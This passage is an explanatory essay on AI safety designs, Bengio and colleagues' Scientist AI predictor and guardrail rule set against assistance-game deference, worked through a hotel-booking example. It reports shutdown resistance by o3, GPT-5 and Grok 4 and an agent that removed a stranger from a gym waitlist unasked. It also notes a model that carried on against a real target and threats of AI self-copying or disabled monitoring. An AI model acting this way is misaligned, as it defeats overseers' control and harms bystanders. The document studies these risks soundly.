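Here both 20% and 90% satisfy the equation. Either would be accurate if the scaffold published it, so they can't be ranked by accuracy, yet the choice determines whether the hotel is likely to fill. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast. That would presumably be 20%, because it is closer to one half, and the Grand would probably have empty rooms on Saturday.

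This keeps the decision out of the predictor, but somebody still has to make it, and even a rule that ignores consequences will affect what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that evaluating hypothetical questions like these accurately is an open problem. A predictor that had seen few cases of people reacting to its forecasts might misjudge how they would react.

### Answers and moves

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a predictor from an agent that wants to steer people by why it produces one number rather than another. An honest predictor's 0.6 would stay the same if only Harriet's likely reaction to it changed. A sceptic could say that calling the output an answer changes nothing, since people react to the number and such an agent could produce the same one. Bengio and colleagues wouldn't disagree about the label, because they also treat releasing a prediction as an action.

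More precisely, a predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling the possible futures in a question, while keeping the past and the prior probabilities fixed, shuffles its answers in the same way.

In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker while making only accurate forecasts. To steer it towards +5 from anywhere, the predictor would have to favour steps to the right at both +3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images in this setup, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours the right at +3 must favour the left at −3, and can't steer towards +5 from both positions.

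It can steer towards 0, however, by favouring the left at +3 and the right at −3. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception. The test rules out preferences that distinguish between futures the prior treats alike, and a preference for the exact middle doesn't do that. Real situations also have fewer symmetries than a marker on a line, and they don't work out how much protection remains when symmetries are few.

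The distinction between answers and moves is therefore real, but a system's name doesn't guarantee that the distinction holds once the system is trained. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be consequence-invariant, because they think it unrealistic to require this of every imperfect predictor produced along the way. They say even this requirement is difficult to verify from a system's behavior.

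### Shutdown resistance in language models

Existing language models can resist shutdown even though nobody wrote down an objective for them. In their experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, warned them of a shutdown partway through, and counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

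The rates fell when the researchers told the models to comply, but not equally:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Put it ahead of every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad gives only Grok 4's results for the two stronger instructions. He also reports that the DeepMind researchers could end the resistance either by explaining how to comply or by explaining why the shutdown was happening. When they told three models that a more capable system would replace them, none resisted.

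Nobody had told the models to preserve themselves, but they had been told to finish the maths problems, and that objective gave them the same kind of reason to avoid an interruption as Robbie's booking gave Robbie. The high rates of resistance before any instruction to comply therefore don't require a hidden goal of staying on, although LawZero cites shutdown resistance as a sign of implicit agency.

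Grok 4's 72% is harder to explain this way, because the model had now been instructed to allow the shutdown. A learned tendency to finish tasks may have outweighed the instruction, or the model may not have understood what it was supposed to do, as the DeepMind results suggest but don't prove. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single harmless task, and that one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble after the first instruction.

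These tests support a limited version of LawZero's point. Training can produce a tendency to continue that nobody specified, so the absence of a written objective is poor evidence that a system has none. The tests don't show that a system can lack an objective. Developers trained all thirteen models to predict human text and then to carry out tasks, so the experiment couldn't compare them with a predictor trained without feedback about consequences.

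Such a predictor couldn't take the test on its own, because it can't request a maths problem. Somebody would have to build a scaffold that requested problems based on the predictor's answers. If the combined system then resisted shutdown, the researchers would have to work out whether the cause was the scaffold's instructions, the predictor's errors or a hidden goal.

### Tests of the predictor itself

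No published test of a Scientist AI predictor appears to exist. LawZero's list of research includes none, and Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safety measures for whole systems, describes the Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

Bengio and colleagues suggest an easier experiment, which is to train an existing language model further on contextualised data towards the new target. If its answers became more accurate and less sycophantic, that would be evidence for the method. It would be weaker evidence about whether the full design avoids acquiring goals, because the real predictor is supposed to start from random settings, while the existing model would keep what it had already learned from imitating people.

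The paper also describes how to look for evidence against the safety bound by training many predictors, grouping those with similar losses, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. The claim would still be unconfirmed if none turned up, because the search might have missed them.

LawZero may soon be able to try some of this. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that it would spend part of the C$300 million on the computing power it says it needs to pursue its research at scale.

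## The hotel booking again: what is gained and lost without an objective

A predictor can give Harriet the probability that she would be glad to have the room, but she has to decide whether to book it. An uncertain agent makes the decision itself whenever it expects to do better than she would. In Neth's confident case, Robbie believes the room is worth between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely, and she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Robbie stops asking when her error rate is above about 1.2%, so here it decides without her. The sums below are illustrations that build on Neth's example and don't come from any of the papers.

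### If the estimate is right, and if it is backwards

Robbie books without asking, which is worth 40 points. The predictor would return a 90% chance that Harriet would be glad of the room, and leaving the decision to her is worth 39.68. If the estimate is right, she loses 0.32 points by doing without the agent, less than 1% of the booking's value.

Now suppose the estimate is badly wrong and the true range is −90 to +10. Perhaps Robbie learned her tastes from business trips and she is paying for this one herself. Booking is then worth −40. If she decides, there is a 10% chance that the room is good, with an average value of 5, and a 90% chance that it is bad, with an average of −45. Her decision is worth

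0.1 × 0.98 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.02 × 45 = 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32.

| | Estimate right (−10 to +90) | Estimate backwards (−90 to +10) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie books without asking | 40 | −40 |
| Harriet decides | 39.68 | −0.32 |

Overriding her gains 0.32 points in the first case and loses 39.68 in the second. If q is the chance that the estimate is backwards, overriding pays only if

(1 − q) × 0.32 > q × 39.68,

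which means that q must be below 0.8%. Robbie can be 90% sure that Harriet would like the room and still fall well short of the 99.2% confidence it would need in its whole picture of her tastes.

An agent that included this chance in its prior would defer. If it gave the backwards range a 1% probability, it would value booking at 39.2 and asking at 39.28. At 5%, the values would be 36 and 37.68. The comparison therefore counts only against agents whose uncertainty leaves out their own possible mistakes, as Carey's assistant with the sign error did.

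The predictor can make the same mistake and return 90% when the right answer is 10%. Harriet is protected only if she judges for herself. If she books whenever the estimate is above one half, she gets 40 points when it is right and −40 when it is wrong, as she would with Robbie. If she follows the estimate half the time and her own judgement otherwise, she still loses about 20 points on average when the estimate is backwards.

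She might even have a good reason to follow it. If the forecast is right and she knows that she errs 2% of the time, a room she feels like refusing is still worth about +2.8 to her on average, so she should book it. This would recover the missing 0.32 points but expose her to the loss of 40, though she would still have a chance to notice that the bill is coming to her.

### What a question costs

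So far the example has ignored the value of Harriet's time. Suppose now that each question uses 2 points' worth of her attention, and that she always answers correctly. On the range from −10 to +90, Robbie should then book without asking, as with the phone call that spoiled her evening, because this saves her 1.5 points. He should still ask on the range from −40 to +60, where asking gains her 6 points.

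An agent that works out the deference incentive can tell these cases apart. Say Harriet makes ten trips, nine of the first kind and one of the second:

| | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| Robbie asks only about the doubtful trip | 9 × 40 + 16 = 376 |
| Robbie books everything without asking | 9 × 40 + 10 = 370 |
| Harriet decides every time | 9 × 38.5 + 16 = 362.5 |

A predictor that leaves every decision to her comes last, even though she never makes a mistake. The loss would be larger for an assistant that handles hundreds of small choices, because few people would want to approve each one.

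But counting the demand on Harriet's attention also makes overriding her look better. If she errs 2% of the time and each question subtracts 2 points, Robbie gains 2.32 points by booking without asking, provided its estimate is right. Overriding her is then better on average unless the chance of a backwards estimate is above 5.8%, compared with 0.8% when questions subtracted nothing. So the busier Harriet is, the bigger the risk of a serious error a well-calibrated agent will accept on her behalf.

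Ordinary software could do the same sorting with a predictor. It might book whenever the predicted chance of an unwelcome room is 15% or less, and ask Harriet otherwise. That also scores 376, so the software is as useful as Robbie, but it achieves this by taking the same risk. It books nine rooms without asking, and if the forecasts behind those bookings are backwards, Harriet loses 40 points each time.

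### A guardrail instead of a person

Suppose nobody asks Harriet, and a guardrail blocks any booking with more than a 5% chance of being unwelcome. The room whose value ranges from −10 to +90 has a 10% chance of being unwelcome, so the guardrail blocks it and Harriet forfeits 40 points. If the estimate is backwards, blocking the room saves her 40 points. The guardrail is therefore better than booking outright only if the estimate is more likely than not to be backwards. Letting Harriet decide was worthwhile even when that chance was 0.8%.

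The rule does badly because it considers only the chance that a booking would be a mistake, regardless of how much could be gained or lost. Here the mistakes average −5 and the good outcomes average +45. If the range moved up by five points, to between −5 and +95, the chance of a mistake would be exactly 5% and the guardrail would allow the booking, which would be worth 45 on average. The guardrail would also allow a plan with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is worth about −9 on average.

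If the software passes a blocked booking to Harriet, she gets 39.68 points instead of 0. The 5% rule then determines only when the software asks her, and she decides whether to book the room. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the Scientist AI guardrail that can hand difficult cases to people. It also suggests falling back on a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits.

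Their guardrail also handles vague instructions. It estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. For example, Harriet's instruction not to overspend might refer to her monthly budget or to her usual price per night. If a booking has a 4% chance of breaking each limit, and the two are independent, the chance that it breaks at least one is 7.8%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the booking, even though it would pass under either reading alone. This is sensible for dangerous actions, but if the guardrail counts many strained readings, it could block almost anything.

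The guardrail can also reject questions that assume something almost impossible. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so any answer would be consistent with the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a capable AI could use such cases as loopholes.

### The Scientist AI's guardrail rule

The guardrail in the safety bound of Bengio and colleagues is a later version of this one. For a harmful event H that the designers have named, the scaffold uses the predictor's estimates to calculate

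increase = max(0, logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p. If the increase is at least a chosen threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer. The same test can apply to an action, such as making the booking.

Suppose H is the event that Harriet can't pay her rent this month. Its probability is 1% if nobody books the room and 1.2% if somebody does. Booking the room raises the log-odds of H by about 0.18, so with α set at 0.5, the booking goes ahead. The 10% chance that she would rather not have the room doesn't affect the decision, because the designers didn't name that as the harm.

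If they had, the rule would be hard to satisfy. Booking would raise the chance of an unwelcome room from 0 to 10%, an infinite increase in log-odds. To avoid infinities, Bengio and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for every probability. With a minimum of 0.1%, the increase would be about 4.7, still far above 0.5. The rule is meant for serious harms and would work poorly for choosing hotel rooms.

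A limit on the increase in log-odds is also much stricter for rare harms than for common ones. With α at 0.5, the rule blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It allows an answer that raises the chance from 40% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41. The floor of 0.1% would let the first answer through, since both probabilities would count as 0.1%, but it wouldn't stop the second. Being stricter about rare harms may suit catastrophes, where doubling a tiny chance matters a great deal. For everyday harms, designers would probably want a limit on the absolute increase as well.

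Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that situations where withholding is also risky need a separate analysis. Suppose Harriet is stranded on a freezing night and has a 50% chance of coming to harm if the system does nothing. An answer that raised this chance to 55% would add only 0.2 to the log-odds, so the rule would release it. A careful assistant would look for a third option, such as a different hotel, but the rule only compares one answer with silence.

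The threshold α applies to single answers, while the safety bound concerns the total risk of the deployment. For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers. A budget of 1 spread over 20 answers would allow 0.05 each if the increases were additive, and whoever deploys the system would have to show that they are.

The rule also doesn't count the good an answer might do. *AI Safety* describes a broader check, in which the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate benefits as well as harms. Before installing a software patch, for instance, it would estimate how likely the patch is to fix a weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. It could then allow the patch, require more tests, ask a person or choose a safer action.

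### What the agent offered Harriet

The deferring agent had a reason to keep its off switch working. When Robbie's range runs from −40 to +60 and it trusts Harriet completely, asking gains 8 points, so it would give up as many as that to have a broken switch repaired. With a range from −10 to +90, it would give up only half a point. If Harriet errs 2% of the time, Robbie with this second range would rather leave the switch broken.

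The predictor has no such reason, and if training has worked, it has no plan for the switch to interrupt. But the scaffold might have a plan, and the guardrail can help there. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events include a system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off the monitoring. A guardrail for that event could block attempts to disable a switch, but it wouldn't repair a worn-out one, so people would have to test the switch themselves. *AI Safety* also recommends a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to people by another route. Such a monitor might notice a broken switch before anyone needed it.

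Robbie also asked before acting when it was unsure enough. A predictor that only answers questions has nothing to ask permission for, but software that acts on the answers does. *AI Safety* recounts a case that ABC News reported in Australia, in which someone who was fourth on a gym-class waiting list asked an AI agent to move them up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user up to third. The user hadn't told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the reservation.

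An agent that was unsure whether its user would accept this would have had a good reason to ask first. That reason depends on the user caring about the stranger, because in the off-switch game, other people's losses count only as far as the human minds them. A guardrail could count the stranger's loss directly if its designers had listed it as a harm. The gym could also have prevented this incident by checking who was making the request. The agent was neither an assistance-game robot nor a Scientist AI, so the incident doesn't test either design. But it shows that a rule about approval has to cover the steps an agent takes as well as the result it was asked for.

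The same paper describes security tests in which agents using Anthropic's Claude models believed they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. One model recognised that its target was probably real and continued, while a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Both outcomes depended on the model's own judgement. *AI Safety* recommends that the surrounding software pause or call a person when there is evidence that a target is real, and that people decide in advance which actions need approval.

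Without an agent, someone or something else also has to gather missing information. The predictor won't ask Harriet whether she is paying, even if her answer would resolve its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold search databases or run other tools, and the predictor uses the results only as evidence for the current question. They want any learned component that chooses these searches to be rewarded for improving the predictor's accuracy, not for what happens in the world afterwards. They leave the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

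Deference also lets Robbie distinguish a correction from an accident. If a power cut stops the booking halfway through, Robbie learns nothing about the room and should still value it at +10, the average of the range from −40 to +60. If Harriet, who never makes mistakes, stops it, the room must be worth between −40 and 0, so Robbie's average falls to −20 and it drops the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores this evidence will probably have a reason either to protect itself or to switch itself off.

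The predictor can make the same inference. If a power cut has a 1% chance of stopping any booking, and nobody knows why this one stopped, the predictor should return a 98.5% chance that Harriet didn't want the room. But somebody has to include the interruption in the question, because the predictor doesn't retain it, and make sure the next booking takes the answer into account. Ordinary software can do both easily if the programmers have thought of them.

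Sometimes Harriet can't be reached, perhaps on a long flight. Robbie can still book the room, which is worth 10 on the less certain range and 40 on the confident one. A predictor by itself gets her nothing, however good its forecast. If the room will be gone when she lands, this loss is probably the largest in the comparison.

A scaffold with standing instructions could book for her, but would lose 40 if the forecast was backwards. It might do better to hold a refundable room for a fee of 1 point and let her decide later. If she errs 2% of the time, this is worth 38.68 when the confident forecast is right and −1.32 when it is backwards. Robbie could do the same, but on the confident range it prefers to book outright because it doesn't think the protection is worth the fee. A programmer could require the scaffold to hold the room.

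Robbie could also overrule a plain mistake. The predictor can't, although it can estimate the chance that a refusal is a mistake. With the range from −10 to +90 and an error rate of 2%, there is about a 16% chance that Harriet would have liked a room she refuses. Software could show her this number and ask whether she is sure.

That simple question works surprisingly well. Suppose her second answer replaces the first, and her errors are independent. She now loses a good room only if she errs twice, which happens 0.04% of the time, and she accepts a bad one 3.96% of the time. The decision is worth

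0.9 × 0.9996 × 45 − 0.1 × 0.0396 × 5 ≈ 40.46,

which is more than the 40 points Robbie gets by overriding her. If the estimate is backwards, she loses only about 1.1 points on average. Even Robbie would now prefer to ask, if her attention were free.

The calculation works for misheard answers and slips of the finger, but not for a person who is deceiving herself, because she would probably repeat the same answer. It also doesn't help with the toddler in the driverless car, because parents and engineers would still have to decide who can use the switch.

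### Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful

Designers could try to make a robot defer more by increasing its uncertainty, for instance by programming it to believe that a customer's signals are noisier than they really are. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much added uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

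This can happen in the hotel example. Suppose the evidence supports a range from −10 to +90, but the designer programs Robbie with a range from −60 to +140. The average is still 40, but Robbie calculates a 30% chance that booking is a mistake. With Harriet's error rate at 2%, it expects to gain 7.84 points by asking her, but asking actually loses 0.32 on average. If each question also takes attention worth 5 points to her, Robbie will still ask, and she will be 5.32 points worse off on average than if it had booked without asking.

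Ignoring Harriet's old reviews loses her more when there are more hotels to choose from. As an extreme case, suppose one hotel is worth 40 to her, every other hotel is worth less than 0, and Robbie can make only one proposal. If Robbie learns from the reviews, it proposes the right hotel and gets her 40 points. If it dismisses them as too noisy, it has to guess. A faultless Harriet refuses any bad proposal, but she still misses the good hotel, so a wrong guess gets her 0. Robbie's proposal is therefore worth 20 on average with two hotels and 4 with ten.

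Exaggerated uncertainty protects her if Robbie's estimate is backwards. But if the chance of this is above 0.8%, an accurate prior would already include it, and Robbie would defer without any exaggeration. Designers have a reason to exaggerate only if they suspect an error they can't describe well enough to put in the prior. This may be a common situation, and it is the one Carey had in mind.

With a predictor, designers can make the system more cautious without distorting its estimates. They can lower the guardrail's threshold, or require Harriet's approval more often, while the forecast stays at 90%. A stricter threshold still blocks rooms she would have liked, but people can see the threshold and change it. If they raised it from 5% to 10%, the guardrail would allow this booking, and nobody would have to retrain the predictor.
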